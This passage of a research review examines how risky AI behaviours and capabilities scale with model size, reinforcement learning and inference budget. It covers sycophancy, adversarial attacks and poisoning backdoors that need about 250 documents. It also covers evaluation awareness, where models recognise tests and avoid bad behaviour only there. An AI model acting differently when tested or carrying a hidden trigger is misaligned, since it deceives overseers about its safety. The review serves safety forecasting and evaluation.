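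A bad tendency can increase with model size if it is common in the training text, because larger models imitate people more closely, including their mistakes. It can decrease because larger models follow instructions better or learn more from safety training. It can also rise and then fall if the skill that causes the bad behaviour appears at a smaller size than the skill that corrects it. A small model may look well behaved only because it lacks an ability that the bad behaviour requires. For example, a model can't flatter users by agreeing with their opinions if it can't work out what those opinions are.

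Forecasters have to establish whether a risky behaviour increases or decreases with model size, as well as how quickly. In several of the studies below, using a different prompt, measure or kind of post-training changed the direction of the trend.

### Early tests on which larger models did worse

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested four model families, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave an unhelpful remark about glass and reflections, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

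Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are common in the training text. A model that predicts the text better will produce more of them. As a check, they asked ordinary trivia questions with the same grammar, and the larger models did better on those.

Two features of the test made the trend look worse. The researchers selected 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which counted against that model. They also scored "No comment" as truthful, which favours small models that say little. But neither feature explains the whole result. In a multiple-choice version, where models can't give vague answers, a GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was still 12% less truthful than one with 125 million.

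In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write behavioural tests. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, they found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer, a behaviour called sycophancy.

Perez also helped to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest attracted 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no entry was good enough for a higher prize. The organisers tested the entries on model families from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with training compute from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Some of the families were private, so contestants could not tailor tasks to them. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with at least 98% of the official answers on almost every task.

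McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models did worse on certain tasks. Some tasks gave instructions that conflicted with a strong habit from training. For example, when asked to copy out a sentence containing a typo, larger models more often corrected it. On one logical inference task, models seemed to make mistakes by imitating faulty patterns in their training text. Other tasks contained an easier task that distracted from the real one, such as a question with "not" inserted, which models could answer as if the word were missing. The rest gave correct but misleading examples in the prompt.

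### Trends that turned round

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended these curves by testing Google's PaLM models on all 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, meaning that scores kept falling as models grew. On six, scores fell and then rose again, which is called U-shaped scaling, and on the last they rose throughout.

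Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation based on distraction. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a distracting task leads to the wrong one. A small model can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, so it guesses and scores 50%. A medium-sized model does the distracting task 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it scores 10%. A large model does the real task 70% of the time and otherwise behaves like the medium-sized model, so it scores 73%. A forecaster who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would have expected the large one to fail almost completely.

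A problem can persist even when its scaling curve is U-shaped. On several tasks PaLM's largest version did no better than its smallest, and GPT-4 still corrected the typo in one example that McKenzie and colleagues give. The trend also depended on the prompt, since adding a single worked example made the four remaining inverse trends U-shaped or flat. Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on a task where models had to resist an instruction hidden in the input.

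The trend on TruthfulQA has reversed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that among newer chat models, the more capable ones scored higher on a multiple-choice version, with a rank correlation of 0.81. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.) The correlation was 0.70 among base models, so instruction training can't be the only reason.

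Inverse scaling still occurs, but it is now easier to find in narrow tasks than in overall scores. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined four families of models that process images and text. Overall accuracy mostly rose with size, but in three of the families, the larger model did clearly worse in 3% to 4% of comparisons on individual subtasks. Most of the affected performance curves went up and down as size increased instead of falling steadily.

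The scoring rule can also determine whether forecasts appear to get better or worse as models become more capable. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) asked models to forecast future events and scored the same forecasts in two ways. More capable models did better under a rule that scores the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but worse under one that scores the whole range of values a model considers possible. The paper attributes the worse scores to overcommitment, and this decline had not reversed even in the most advanced models.

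### Conflicting results on sycophancy

Researchers still disagree about whether sycophancy rises with scale. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez's finding did not hold for OpenAI's base models. The same review cites one study in which both scale and instruction training increased sycophancy. It also cites a study of 17 models in which training on human preferences increased sycophancy, but larger models were more resistant to it.

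In newer tests, larger models are mostly less sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared models' answers to factual questions with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. Larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user was wrong. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

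Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the test questions. Agreeing with the user on a question with no correct answer mainly reflects a readiness to please. When a question has a correct answer, a model that is more certain of it can also resist the user more easily. Factual tests therefore measure capability as well as this tendency, which gives larger models an advantage.

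The evidence for any one family is also often limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier studies of how undesirable behaviour changes with model size and notes that most compare only two to five sizes within one family.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the text a model learns from. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Susceptibility to poisoning is more a weakness than a tendency, but it raises the same forecasting problem.

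An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), used 100 poisoned examples on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as the smallest one.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the same question in 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 0% to 2% of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests, to be biased against a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored the behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score each model had before fine-tuning, to measure only what the model had learned.

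| Behaviour | Slope per unit of log parameters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.024 | 0.016 |

If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual in such regressions, a model ten times larger would learn about 0.15 more harmful compliance on the 0-to-1 scale. The slope for the insecure-code backdoor could be due to chance. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models learned less than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the smaller Gemma 2 models are unusually vulnerable. When Gemma 2 is excluded, the overall trend is stronger and is statistically significant for all three behaviours by the end of fine-tuning.

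Every dataset in this experiment was the same size, so a poisoning rate of 2% always meant 100 examples. The results show that larger models learn more from the same poisoned dataset, but they can't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts when larger models train on more text, as they usually do in practice.

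Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted the attack as a success if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

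The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. This held even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller models also made little difference. The number of poisoned documents needed was therefore close to constant, so the share of the training data that had to be poisoned fell steeply as the amount of data grew.

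Before this study, researchers commonly described such attacks by the share of training text an attacker controls. The table starts from the smallest model and applies both assumptions to two much larger training sets.

| Training text | Documents needed if the share is constant | Documents needed if the number is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 250 | 250 |
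| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 5,400 | 250 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 29,000 | 250 |
| 50 trillion tokens (MAI-Base-2) | 1.04 million | 250 |

Growth in training data protects large models under the first assumption, because few attackers could plant a million documents, but not under the second. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough in the second row, which contradicts the first assumption. The last two rows are untested extrapolations.

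The "near-constant" requirement could still rise somewhat with model size, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents. Suppose the smallest model needed just over 100 and the largest needed 250. If the requirement kept growing at that rate, as a power law in the amount of text, 50 trillion tokens would require about 1,200 documents. That is nearly five times the constant-number forecast but almost a thousand times below the constant-share one.

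Whether to measure bad text by number of documents or by share of the training data also depends on the threat. An attacker who can publish only a limited number of web pages controls the number of bad documents rather than their share. A developer's filter that misses a fixed share of bad text lets through more documents as the training data grows, so, based on these results, it would protect large models less well than small ones.

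Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of poisoned examples determined the attack's success even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, they did not test whether a backdoor from initial training would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors. Evaluators who forecast that a large model will pick up a backdoor therefore can't assume that the finished product will still have it.

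### Adversarial prompts

Attackers can also target a finished model by searching for text that makes it give a wrong or forbidden answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models for simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam, then searched automatically for a short string of text that would change the answer when added to the prompt.

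The study measured the attack success rate only on examples that the model had got right before the attack. This separates robustness from capability, because otherwise a small model's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

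The trend was clearer after safety training. Among Qwen2.5 models already trained to refuse harmful requests, each larger model resisted the attack better. Howe and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on examples of successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total because each example took more to process. In earlier work listed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, larger models were also harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, but not otherwise.

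Attackers can also use more compute, and in these experiments they gained when both sides doubled theirs. Their advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage. That forecast depends on the trend continuing well beyond 12 billion parameters and holding for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured a risky capability, political persuasion, directly on people. Almost 77,000 British adults took part in three experiments, in which 19 models tried to change participants' views on 707 political issues. The researchers compared opinions after the conversation with those of a control group that had no conversation. Because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, the results show how well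 models can do it, not how often they would try unprompted.

To study scale, the researchers used 17 base models spanning more than four orders of magnitude in training compute. They gave many of the open models identical conversational training. The others had their developers' own post-training, which varies and is mostly secret.

| Models | Change in persuasion per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
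|---|---|---|
| All | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical post-training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when all models had identical post-training, but commercially trained models showed no reliable trend with size. The interval for the commercially trained group is wide enough to include the overall slope, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

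Two versions of GPT-4o show how post-training can hide a scaling trend. The researchers believed the two were the same size, but in a direct comparison the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. On the overall trend between compute and persuasion, a gain that large would take more than a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger, so a forecast based only on compute would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

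### Safety scores that track capability

If larger models do better on a safety test, the developer may have made them safer, or they may simply be more capable. Ren and colleagues examined this with a method like the one used in pooled studies of published model families. They combined standard benchmarks into one capability score for each model, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. They set the direction of every safety score so that higher meant safer.

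| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

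Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They note that scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on tests of moral behaviour did not. They warn against assuming this holds generally without measuring it.

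The choice of measure can affect a trend as much as the choice of behaviour. Ren and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score, a common measure, correlated 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy correlated 0.20. Evaluators who want to track how a tendency changes with model size need a measure that separates it from accuracy, as Howe and colleagues did by ignoring questions the model had already got wrong.

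A safety measure that correlates closely with capability is a poor measure of safety progress, but the correlation can be useful for forecasting. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves with capability, future models will probably improve on it anyway, so researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. The same reasoning applies to dangers. More capable models know more of the biology in WMDP, so someone who forecasts a rise in general capability can also expect that knowledge to grow.

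The correlation alone is too crude to predict when a model will cross a threshold, because it compares only the order of the models. If three increasingly capable models score 50%, 51% and 52% on one test and 20%, 50% and 80% on another, both correlations are exactly 1. Like any pooled trend, the correlation also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of post-training. Extrapolation can mislead too, since a forecaster using TruthfulQA in 2021 would have wrongly predicted that truthfulness would fall as models became more capable.

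### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these trends come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The 6ND formula gives a training compute of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for Souly and colleagues' largest model and about 1,200 times as much for MAI-Base-2. Few studies have checked whether a trend holds across such a gap in compute, and those that looked at commercial models give little reason to assume that it does.

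Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best test because they used the same method on small open models and on some of the most advanced models of the time. The trend with model size was clear among the models with identical post-training but disappeared among the commercial ones. Scale may still have affected the commercial models, but differences in their post-training made any effect impossible to detect.

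*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared sycophancy in the larger Pro and smaller Flash models of two generations of Google's Gemini. In Gemini 2.5, Pro was more sycophantic, with an average score of 1.94 against 1.71 for Flash. In Gemini 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53. Pro's score fell by 0.48 between generations, about twice the largest gap between Pro and Flash. These results show that the relationship between size and sycophancy can reverse within one company's models, but they can't be used to fit a scaling curve because each generation has only two models and their sizes are unpublished.

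Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models on poisoned data through the company's public service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o acquired almost the maximum political bias, so the weakness found in open models exists in commercial ones too. The trend with model size is harder to confirm because OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, and its moderation system blocked some of the experiments. Most of the models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini, which is not the largest judging by its name, learned it to a moderate degree.

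### How awareness of testing bends the curve

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, could distort all of these trends, especially if it grows with scale.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to try to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and they used the distance from 0.5 as the score. They reported that this score rose with model size as a power law.

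The evidence for that law is weak. The main analysis included five sizes of Gemma 3 but only one or two sizes from each of the other families. The researchers left out Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected these models had been trained on similar test data. Changing the prompt format also substantially altered one model's result.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. He also asked the models directly whether each of 400 prompts came from a test or from ordinary use.

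| Model | Parameters | AUROC of the probe | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
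| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

As model size increases, the awareness signal in Qwen 2.5 rises, falls and partly recovers, while in Gemma 2 it falls steadily. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen. These results rule out a power law that holds in every family, though awareness could still rise with scale in some families.

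A model may not act on a strong internal signal. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.873, but its answers were little better than guesses. Neither study tested leading commercial models, whose internal activity outsiders usually can't see.

A simple formula shows what awareness would do to a forecast:

m = p × (1 − r)

Here p is how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use, m is how often it does so in the test, and r is the share of would-be bad responses that the model avoids because it has recognised the test. If r is the same at every size, the measured curve has the same shape as the curve for ordinary use but is lower and shallower. The shape changes if r rises with size, as in this invented example.

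| Training compute | Bad behaviour in ordinary use (p) | Share avoided in the test (r) | Measured rate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 30% | 40% | 18% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40% | 70% | 12% |

The behaviour becomes steadily more common as models get larger, but the test results rise, level off and then fall. An evaluator could easily mistake the fall for successful safety training or for a natural reversal like those in the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

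An evaluator can in principle correct the measured rate by dividing it by 1 − r, but the result is very sensitive to r. For the largest model, the true r of 70% gives the correct rate of 40%. An estimate of 60% for r would give a rate of 30%, and an estimate of 80% would give 60%.

A more practical check is to run two versions of the same test at every model size, one obviously artificial and one as close as possible to ordinary use. If the gap between the results widens as models grow, awareness of being tested is probably affecting the trend. A constant gap is less informative, because the largest models may have recognised both versions as tests.

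## Experiments that vary post-training and inference compute

Hackenburg and colleagues found that one of the two GPT-4o versions in their study was more persuasive than the other, a difference that model size could not explain. Parameters, training text and pre-training compute no longer rank leading models reliably, because developers now have two other important ways to use computing power. They can give a model more reinforcement learning after its initial training and let it work longer on each task, which uses inference compute.

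Researchers have forecast the effects of reinforcement learning fairly well, but mostly when extrapolating to only two or three times the compute they had already observed. Inference compute can change results even more, since a model may fail a task completely until an evaluator allows it tens of millions of tokens. Forecasts of what a larger model could do can therefore be badly wrong if they extrapolate a trend measured at a single inference budget.

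### What a 6ND estimate leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the result. Many models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. The 6ND formula does not include reinforcement-learning compute.

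Training compute does not include the compute a model uses when it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that longer reasoning has helped most with complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on some tests.

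### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and set aside 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

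Here C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the forecast. However, they extrapolated by factors of 2 and 2.8, while Bu and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about 130 in their forecast of pre-training loss. Each forecast also covered the rest of a run that had already begun, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

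The ceiling depends on details that outsiders rarely know. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of the final recipe suggested a margin of error of 0.02, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Some changes, such as larger training batches, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. An evaluator therefore can't safely apply a ceiling estimated for one company's model to another's, or assume that the recipe with the best early results will give the best final results.

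A short run may not be enough to estimate its own ceiling either. The table shows two invented curves that both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 15,000.

| GPU-hours | Score with a 60% ceiling | Score with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 4,000 | 31.4% | 32.6% |
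| 20,000 | 46.7% | 54.3% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 72.2% |

After 4,000 GPU-hours the curves are only about a point apart, which ordinary noise could hide. By 100,000 they are 16 points apart.

### Larger models and other subjects

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) did 63 reinforcement-learning runs on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Using results from the models with up to 32 billion parameters, they accurately predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would improve at mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage levelled off after 32 billion parameters.

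Their formula makes the share of wrong answers a power law in compute, so errors would approach zero with enough training. Khatri and colleagues' curve usually levels off well below a perfect score. Each formula fitted its own data well, but the two give different predictions for much more training.

The gains in Tan and colleagues' experiments were largely limited to mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions rose only slightly, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A forecast of mathematical ability would have been a poor predictor of other skills, including dangerous ones.

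Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pre-training and reinforcement learning interact. They used chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then gave them reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Most runs were too short to show a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute.

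Chess models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those trained on more games improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. If larger models behave the same way, an evaluator can't measure the effect of reinforcement learning on one model and add it to a forecast for a better-trained one.

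Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on skills outside the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. An S-shaped curve and a straight line were almost indistinguishable in the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

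Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can improve a model's first attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. This was the most common pattern when they compared one attempt with 1,024, especially in mathematics. On one planning task, both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Whether reinforcement learning has made a model more capable can therefore depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

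### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 0.1% chance of succeeding per attempt will almost certainly fail a test that allows only a few attempts, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues systematically studied the effect of giving models many attempts at each problem. According to METR (2026), the share of problems that models solved at least once kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts, often almost linearly with the logarithm of that number. But someone still has to pick out the correct answer from the wrong ones. Without an automatic check, common selection methods such as majority voting stopped improving after several hundred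 attempts.

The risk from repeated attempts depends partly on whether the user can tell which ones worked. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt has worked and discard the failures. A novice following a model's laboratory instructions may not be able to tell, so a high score over 1,000 attempts would exaggerate how much the model helps that person.

### Scores against token budget

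An evaluator can also let a single attempt run for longer, so that the model can test its work and recover from mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In the main experiment, six Anthropic and OpenAI models took five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right. When a model's context filled up, it summarized its earlier work and continued from the summary.

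The table compares scores at the top of the usual range of budgets with scores at the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
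| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath test had only twelve problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget was small, yet all six models levelled off within it, perhaps because they could not check their advice.

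These scores credit a model if any of its submissions was correct, even when it couldn't identify which one. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the no-feedback runs by only the first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use. Success rates then fell on most benchmarks.

They then estimated whether a fixed number of tokens works better as one long attempt or ten shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it by only about 3 percentage points on average, and the newest models did better with one long attempt. An evaluator who always uses ten short attempts would therefore understate progress between model generations on FrontierMath.

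### A capability that appears at 30 million tokens

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, and a forecaster could have concluded that the models lacked the capability.

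Partial scores give more warning than pass/fail scores. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the average number of steps completed with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off.

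The same happens with shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million. Overall success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains such steady trends by looking at individual tasks. Success on each task rises along an S-shaped curve over a fairly narrow range of budgets, but that range differs between tasks, so the average over many tasks rises smoothly.

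AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take to do it, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

The token budget also affects forecasts of capability over time. AISI estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that each model could complete with 80% reliability. For one recent model, this length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend among leading models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

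### Why a product line makes a poor ladder

A company that sells small, medium and large models under one name may have trained them differently, so outsiders can't assume that the models differ only in size.

A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model then benefits from compute spent on the large one, though its compute figure may not include that compute. This makes the small model look better for its size and the family's slope look shallower, so a forecast for the next large model will tend to be too low. Extra reinforcement learning for the largest model has the opposite effect.

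A company can also train a small model on far more text than is optimal for its training compute, to make the model cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that published models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the optimal size under the Chinchilla scaling law.

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants show how this can hide the effect of size. With 20 training tokens per parameter, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters cuts the loss from 2.18 to 1.94. Training the smaller model on 14 trillion tokens instead lowers its loss to 1.96. The larger model then seems barely better, although only the smaller model's training changed. Both models also used the same training compute, so evaluators can't use the pair to measure the effect of more compute.

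OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a real example of the difficulty. The company released both on the same day with open weights.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 9 |

The larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so by the 6ND formula it processed about six times as many tokens, unless much of the extra compute went into post-training. In either case, the two models differ in training as well as size.

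Ruiloba Portilla compared a larger and a smaller model at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but the size of its lead depended on the effort level. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model did, so its lead grew with effort. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more from each extra token. An evaluator who tested both models at only one effort level would therefore get one of several possible slopes of score against model size.

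Models in a commercial family can share an architecture and still differ in training text or distillation, but researchers often assume they differ only in size. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe model families, including released Qwen and Gemma models, as trained in the same way and differing only in scale. Tan and colleagues reasoned that parameter count was the only variable in their Qwen2.5 experiments because the models share an architecture. Both groups' forecasts can still be accurate within those families, but they don't isolate the effect of size.

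### Measuring a surface

An evaluator should test every member of a family at several inference budgets and put equal effort into getting the best performance from each. This work, called elicitation, includes writing prompts, providing tools and choosing how many attempts to allow. If evaluators spend a month improving the set-up for the largest model and an afternoon on the smallest, the slope across the family will partly reflect the difference in effort.

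Evaluators can give each model equal effort by trying the same number of prompts on each, with the same tools, feedback and limits. The prompts can differ, since the best prompt for one model may confuse another. Evaluators should also compare one long attempt with several short ones, because models differ in which works better for them.

The result is a surface, with a score for each combination of training compute and inference budget. In this invented example, the last row is extrapolated from a straight line fitted to the logits in each column.

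| Training compute | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5% | 22% | 48% |
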